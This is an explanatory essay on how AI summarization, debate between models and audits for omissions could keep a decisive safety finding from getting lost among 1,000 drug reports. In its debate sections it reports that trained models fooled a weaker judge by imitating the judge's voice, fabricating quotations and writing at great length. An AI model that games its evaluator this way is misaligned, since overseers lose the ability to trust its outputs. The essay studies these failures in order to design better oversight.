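The regulator's problem resembles the favourable case, since nobody can read all 1,000 reports. But if the debate narrows the decision to three or four of them, the regulator should probably read those reports instead of relying on the debaters.

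### One agent for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a different design, MADAM-RAG, which gives each document its own agent. Each agent first answers the question using only its document. An aggregator model then combines the answers into one, with an explanation, rather than choosing a winner. The agents read this and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

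To test it, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with about 5.5 documents each. Many of the questions are ambiguous. For a question about when Michael Jordan was born, the right response gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Some documents are irrelevant, and in others the researchers replaced the right answer with a false one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

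| Model | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

These gains are modest, and the models are old. Two further tests with Llama are more relevant to minority findings. In one, a single document supported one valid answer, and one to three documents supported another. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less, so having its own agent seems to give a lone document some protection.

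In the other test, two valid answers had one document each, and the researchers added one, two or three misleading documents. With three, the misleading documents outnumbered the correct ones. Accuracy dropped by 46% for both the single prompt and another method that groups documents by whether they agree. MADAM-RAG also got worse but remained more accurate than both, however many misleading documents there were. Using one agent per document therefore reduces the errors caused by a false majority but doesn't eliminate them.

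The aggregator is a weak point for the regulator, because its output is another summary. Adding it made the output more precise, but the output tended to include slightly fewer of the valid answers. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile, since repeating misinformation could do more harm than leaving out a correct answer. For a lone report of liver injury, the opposite is true. With 1,000 reports, the aggregator would also have to read 1,000 responses, 999 of which wouldn't mention liver injury.

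### Does debate help with newer models?

Whether debate can draw a judge's attention to one decisive source depends a lot on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairings of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge.

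Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

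Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed almost nothing. This suggests a simple version for the regulator. The summarization tree produces its summary as usual, one critic with access to all the reports writes a single objection, and the regulator reads both.

Critics may behave worse once they are trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that imitated the judge's voice. With a critic, however, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

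But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and put its claims in bold and capitals. A program that checks quotations would catch the fake ones. Letting the first player reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from replies, perhaps because their critics hadn't been trained to win and seldom invented objections.

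The newest results with human judges are positive but much weaker than those of Khan and colleagues. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics. The researchers deliberately gave about half the judges a false belief about the topic beforehand. Debate raised the share of judges who answered correctly from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Many judges were still wrong after reading the debate, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The debaters had no hidden source text that the judge could rely on, which may explain part of the difference from Khan and colleagues' results.

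Results were mixed for model judges. When the researchers hadn't given the judges a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also studied panels of judges who talked after the debate, which matters if only one judge has understood the decisive point. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, most clearly with seven judges. Among human judges, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, but a vote weighted by each judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. The regulator's panel should probably vote before its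 members discuss the debate.

### Arguments that are too tangled to refute

A judge can easily understand a quotation from the liver trial, but might not understand the reply. Suppose the debater who favours approval claims that all 25 liver injuries among patients on the drug had other causes. It supports this with four technical claims about each patient, covering infections, drinking, other medicines and test results. The other debater is sure that some of these 100 claims are false but can't work out which. If it has to name one, it will probably pick a true one and lose.

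Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. It undermines the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because even the liar may not know where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

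In the liver example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37%. The estimator would then have cast serious doubt on the argument without finding a false claim, and the prover would have to show for which claims 99% is too low.

The method requires stability, which means roughly that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. With stability, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that without stability an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but the debate may stop being useful. A correct argument could then fail to win, and the regulator might reject a fragile but correct case for the drug along with the bad ones.

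### A debate over the 1,000 reports

Suppose the regulator assigns one model to argue for approval and another to argue for refusal. Each can read all 1,000 reports and has 450 words to make its case. The model arguing for refusal searches every report for reasons to refuse, a much clearer task than summarizing ten reports for an unknown purpose. It finds the liver trial and quotes the number of injuries on the drug and on the placebo. A program confirms the quotation. The other model replies that nobody has repeated the trial, and the regulator weighs the finding together with that objection.

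For this to work, four things have to happen. The chances here are invented:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| A debater finds the report | 80% |
| That debater gains by showing it, and does so | 95% |
| The quotation passes the check | 99% |
| The judge gives it proper weight | 85% |

Together these give a 64% chance that the finding has the effect it should. In the original tree, the finding reaches the root 51% of the time, and with the same judge it would have that effect about 44% of the time. Debate therefore looks better, provided the debater finds the report more than about 54% of the time.

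How the debater searches is therefore crucial, because if it relies on the tree's summaries, it will miss whatever they left out. Reading all the reports is feasible, since the first layer of the tree has to do that anyway, but two debaters who each read everything double the amount of reading.

Debate may also reduce false alarms. A debater with 450 words has to choose the few strongest warnings, and its opponent has a reason to expose the bad ones.

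### When both sides prefer silence

If one debater's gain is always the other's loss, any fact that moves the judge must help one of them. But both can still prefer to leave a finding out if the regulator sets up the debate badly. Suppose the question is whether to approve the drug at 10 mg or 20 mg, and the liver injury is equally common at both doses. The finding then favours neither side, so neither has a reason to mention it.

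The same thing can happen with real organizations. If the drug's manufacturer debates a rival whose own drug also damages the liver, publicity about liver injury could hurt them both. The regulator should make sure that at least one debater wins by showing that nobody should take the drug.

### When the evidence is spread out

Debate rewards evidence that is short enough to quote. Suppose no single trial finds serious injury, but ten independent reports each contain slightly abnormal liver tests that favour harm by 2:1. Together, the reports favour harm by 1,024:1. A debater with room for only three reports can show 8:1, and the opponent can fairly call each report weak.

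Irving and colleagues recognized that arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are difficult, and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. The debater could also present the combined figure and let the opponent challenge it by repeated splitting, as with the count of liver tests. This would take more rounds, and the judge would have to understand why ten weak results can add up to a strong one.

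Debate should work better when only two facts are involved, such as the blocked liver enzyme and the heart medicine. A debater that has read both reports can quote them side by side if it has noticed the connection.

### When the decisive fact is an absence

Perhaps the drug's real problem is that no trial lasted long enough to detect liver damage. No passage states this, so there is nothing to quote.

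The image experiment had a small version of this problem. The agents could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest agent couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues thought this restriction was probably why.

A debater can get around this by challenging the opponent to name one report that tested patients' livers after six months. The opponent has a strong incentive to produce such a report if it exists. If the opponent would find an existing report 90% of the time, then a failure to name one is ten times as likely when no such report exists as when one does. But that ratio depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches, and someone has to think of the challenge first.

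### When a striking but poor study wins

A debater who wants the drug refused will use whatever alarms the judge most, perhaps a vivid account of one patient's death from liver failure in a report that doesn't mention the patient's long history of hepatitis. The quotation would pass the check, because the program only confirms that the words are in the report. The worse the judge is at assessing the quality of a study, the more the debater gains from choosing a dramatic one.

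The remedy is to give the other side equal space to answer and the same access to the sources. It could then quote the patient's hospital record, if one of the other reports contains it. The judge also has to be willing to change its mind, and Carro and colleagues found that many people and models were not. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring each debater to give the size, length and comparison group of any study it quotes. Those details would make the liver trial look stronger and the story about one patient look weaker.

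## How can an omission be found when it leaves no trace?

The liver report can still get lost even with flags, dissent channels or debate, so the regulator will want to check the final summary for omissions. Suppose one tree merges 1,000 reports that never mention liver injury, and another merges the real reports but drops the liver finding at the first merge. Both could produce the same 300-word summary, so the regulator couldn't tell that the second tree had lost something, however closely they read it.

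Unlike a false statement, an omission gives a checker no sentence to look up in the sources. Asking a model "Is anything missing?" doesn't solve this, because a 300-word summary of 1,000 reports leaves out nearly everything. The literal answer is always yes, and the question doesn't specify which fact to look for.

### Comparing a text with its original

Models have had trouble finding omissions even when given the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

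The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. It scored 95.4% on the numbers but only 30.9% on the code, where no model scored above 40.0%. Models spotted additions much more easily. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

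Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so the omission of a single finding may be especially hard to detect. Fu and colleagues suggest that a few scattered gaps are harder to reconstruct than long runs of missing lines.

The researchers attribute the general weakness to a language model's attention mechanism, which works by matching against items in the input, so a missing line provides nothing to match. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line. The regulator can't use this fix, because anyone who knew where to put the placeholder would already have found the omission.

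Newer models may be better at finding omissions. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line, but it couldn't check a summary, which rewords almost everything.

### Removing one fact from a clinical note

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a harder case, in which a medical note rewords its source. Some doctors now use "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study by the same team, ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

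A common safeguard is to have a second model read the transcript and the note and report any problems. To test such checkers, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes and used 495 of them. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single error that the researchers had planted. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

The researchers couldn't use doctors' own notes as the standard of completeness because each of the 98 they examined differed from its transcript in at least one important way. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript, then checked the lists and repaired the notes to match.

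The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the checker scored the flawed note below the complete one, with half credit for ties. Guessing would give 0.50. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The versions differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the checker answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

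In practice, a checker gets one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The table shows how often four of the methods flagged a note in that situation.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about errors and omissions, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| The same question, scored from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
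| List the source facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one prompt, with more room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first method looks the most sensitive, but it also flags nearly a third of complete notes. Changing the wording, taking more votes and having a program search for a better prompt mostly made the checker either more or less likely to flag any note, whether or not it was complete.

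A different model, Gemini, did somewhat better with an open question, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of complete ones. It was still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions, so a stronger model may reduce the problem without removing it.

### Turning one open question into many small ones

The last two methods in the table replace the open question with specific ones, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" In the version with separate steps, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A checker then decides whether the note includes each fact, and a program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

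Giving a checker a list of facts helps it find omissions, but most of the improvement comes from having it judge each fact separately. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary checker scored 0.57 on omissions. It scored 0.63 when given a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and 0.79 when asked for a separate verdict on each fact.

How the program combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. A transcript had about 38 facts on average, so one missing fact barely changes the share that the note covers. Coverage averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. With the threshold set so that 2.1% of complete notes raised an alarm, flagging notes by their coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. Averaging can therefore hide a lone omission from the checker, much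 as it hides a lone finding from the regulator.

The method with separate steps identifies which fact is missing, while the single prompt gives only a score. But the single prompt catches more of the critical omissions, 58.9% compared with 39.7%, and costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions where the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else. Of 57 such omissions, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four. That mention was usually under a different heading, so a doctor looking in the right section could miss it.

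This could happen in the regulator's tree too. A summary might drop the liver result from its safety section but still advise doctors to "avoid use in patients with previous liver injury". A checker looking for liver injury could count that as a match, although the advice doesn't state that the drug causes liver injury. The next merge might drop the advice as a minor detail. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

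### Do the results hold for real notes?

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes by the commercial scribes. The separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified failure. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many more facts than the repaired ones, so the original thresholds no longer worked. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single prompt, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed.

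A summarization tree deliberately leaves out far more than a clinical note does. The chance of the finding reaching the regulator would rise from 51% to about 80% if, optimistically, the single prompt caught 58.9% of the liver omissions and the regulator's office passed each recovered finding upward as a sticky flag. The 111 merges would produce about seven false alarms at the 6.2% false alarm rate and about 49 at the 44.2% rate.

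The researchers designed the method with separate steps themselves, and they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. A physician reviewed ten cases where the method and the best ordinary checker disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the method every time, but the physician was one of the authors. The researchers have published the notes, prompts and verdicts from the main test, so others can check those results. No independent clinicians have yet confirmed that a note should contain the removed facts.

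People miss many errors too. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty replies that a model had drafted to patients' messages. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of the time. So people may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. Other published detection rates for people go as high as 92%, mostly on easier tasks, and nobody has tested people on the 495 pairs.

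### Changing the source to test the summary

If a summary reports a fact, it should become less plausible as a summary when someone changes that fact in the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use this to look for omissions. They might change "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "nearly two thirds" and leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source. The measure is

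Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′),

where *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered one, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A large Δ suggests that the summary depends on the fact. A value near zero suggests that the summary leaves it out.

The auditor could change "25 of 3,000 patients" to "5 of 3,000" in the liver report. If the summary's probability barely shifted, the auditor would have reason to suspect an omission.

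The researchers tested four small open models on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They measured the probability that the method would rate a random summary that omitted the fact as more suspicious than a random one that included it. This probability was 0.764 to 0.825 when they averaged over several alterations of each fact, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. When they altered the wrong facts, it fell almost to the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the method does respond to the chosen fact.

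The method also responds to wording. With one alteration per fact, the scores were 0.713 to 0.779. Subtracting the effect of rephrasing the fact lowered them to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method may therefore miss an omission, or suspect one that isn't there, because of how the source is phrased.

Someone also has to choose the fact to alter. A regulator who already knew to ask about the liver trial could search the summary for it. The method would be most useful for automatically checking a long list of facts, but the sources in this test were at most 3,500 characters, much shorter than ten drug reports.

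### Which facts belong on the list?

Deciding whether a summary should contain a fact and checking whether it does are separate problems. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) handles them in two stages, called salience and coverage. Salience here is the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in the summary.

To learn which details doctors include in their summaries, researchers used 5,000 hospital admissions from before most doctors had language models to help them write. A model labelled each of 2.9 million sentences from the patients' records by whether the doctor's summary of the stay reflected it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For a new patient, this smaller model picks the 100 sentences that a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks which of them the AI-written summary leaves out.

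Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. With the new method, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. When a general language model ranked the sentences instead, those averages were 3.32 and 0.68. The new method also cost much less, at 3 to 13 cents a summary.

These figures show how many of the suspected omissions were real, but not how many real ones the method missed. To find that out, the clinicians would have had to read the full records, about 580 sentences per patient. The reviewers also saw only suspected omissions, with no harmless sentences mixed in, so nobody knows how readily they would have confirmed a bad suggestion.

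Learning from past summaries is sensible when the important facts tend to be of the same kinds, but riskier for a rare finding. If past authors usually left out a certain harm, the model would learn to leave it off the list, and the audit would repeat their mistake. The regulator's office could add a second list of any findings that could turn approval into refusal, including those an ordinary summary would be unlikely to mention.

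### High accuracy with most of the evidence missing

Researchers who use language models to pick out relevant papers for a systematic review have a useful measure for such losses. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, call it lost evidence:

lost evidence = relevant items missed / all relevant items.

A model can be highly accurate and still lose most or all of the relevant papers. In an earlier comparison, since reanalysed, the small model Gemma 7B rejected all 4,496 papers, including all 172 relevant ones. It was still 96.17% accurate because most of the papers were irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B was only 91.80% accurate, but it found 82 of the relevant papers and lost 52%.

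In another case, with 9,695 papers, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones. The model that scored best when a missed paper was penalized ten times as heavily as a wrongly included one missed 5.8%. The right ratio depends on the review, but Madeyski and colleagues found that none of the five studies they examined, all of which claimed to save work, had set a penalty for missed papers.

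The same thing can happen with the 1,000 drug reports. If the first layer describes 999 of them well and omits only the liver finding, it handles 99.9% of the reports correctly but loses 100% of the evidence for decisive findings. Calculating the second figure requires knowing which findings should have survived, so the audit has to start from the original reports.

### Following reports up the tree

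A practical audit of the regulator's tree would work like this:

1. Draw some reports at random. Have someone read each one without seeing any of the summaries and write down the findings that the regulator needs.
2. Look for each finding in the first-layer summary, then the second, then the root. Record the first layer where its specific content is missing.
3. Add each lost finding to the root summary and give the result to a judge. See whether the decision changes.
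4. As a comparison, give other judges the unaltered summary, and the summary with an unimportant finding of about the same length added.
5. Add all the lost findings at once and repeat the test.

The first step keeps the summary from influencing the auditor. Someone who has just read that the drug is safe may pass over a table of liver tests. Fox and colleagues took the same precaution when they had the model list the transcript's facts without seeing the note.

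The second step shows what to fix. If most findings disappear at the first merge, the regulator needs better readers or smaller groups at the bottom. If they get vaguer and disappear at later merges, copying their exact wording into higher-level summaries should help more.

The third step separates decisive omissions from harmless ones by putting missing claims back into the summary and testing whether the decision changes. Adding "25 of 3,000 patients on the drug developed serious liver injury" should change an approval to a refusal, while adding the colour of a clinic's medicine cabinet should not. ReadingMachine also puts missing claims back, but it doesn't test whether they affect a decision.

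The comparisons are necessary because judges sometimes change their decisions for no good reason, as some did when Lee and colleagues added random facts to summaries of company filings. A changed decision can also be worse if the judge gives too much weight to a weak but alarming study, so someone should check the quality of any finding that changes the decision.

Combining the findings catches combinations such as the blocked liver enzyme and the heart medicine. This works only if the sample includes both reports and the auditor writes down both facts, even though they look harmless.

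### What can 300 clean reports prove?

Suppose the auditor traces 300 randomly chosen reports and finds that the tree lost nothing important from any of them. If the true loss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest loss rate that would still give such a result at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so *p* is about 1%. A common shortcut is to divide three by the sample size.

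A 1% loss rate would mean about ten lost reports in 1,000, and one of them could be the liver trial. (The sample is nearly a third of the collection, so a more exact calculation lowers the limit to eight.) An audit can therefore support the claim that the tree loses very little without showing that the decision is safe.

If the liver report is the only loss, a random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read 950 reports. At half an hour each, that would take 475 hours, and the tree would have saved almost no work.

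The result is weaker still if most reports contain nothing the regulator needs. If only 100 of the 1,000 contain something it needs, a sample of 300 would include about 30 of them. Finding no losses among those 30 only shows that the tree probably loses fewer than about one in ten.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults. If the tree loses half of all important findings, as it would with an 80% survival rate at each merge, a sample with 30 such findings should reveal about 15 losses. That is enough to show that the tree needs work and to give a rough idea of which layer is causing the losses.

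### Looking where a loss would matter most

To check for rare findings, the auditor should choose many of the reports deliberately, such as those with deaths or serious injuries, large or long trials, or results opposite to those of the rest of their group. Suppose a program uses these signs to pick 100 reports and has an 80% chance of including the liver trial. The auditor would need 800 randomly chosen reports to have the same chance.

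A program that picks out unusual reports by their wording might choose the report about the blue cabinet and skip a liver result in the last table of an otherwise ordinary trial. It would be better to extract the number of serious harms in the drug and placebo groups from every report, then pick the reports with a large difference. The program should also use a different model from the tree's, or at least a different method, so that it is less likely to repeat the tree's mistakes.

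A targeted sample can't be used to estimate the tree's overall loss rate, because it contains the reports most likely to show a problem. The auditor should therefore also trace some random reports from the remaining 900. A random sample of 50 has only about a 6% chance of including any particular report that the program missed. But if the program misses important findings often, some should turn up in the sample, and the auditor would know to change what the program looks for.
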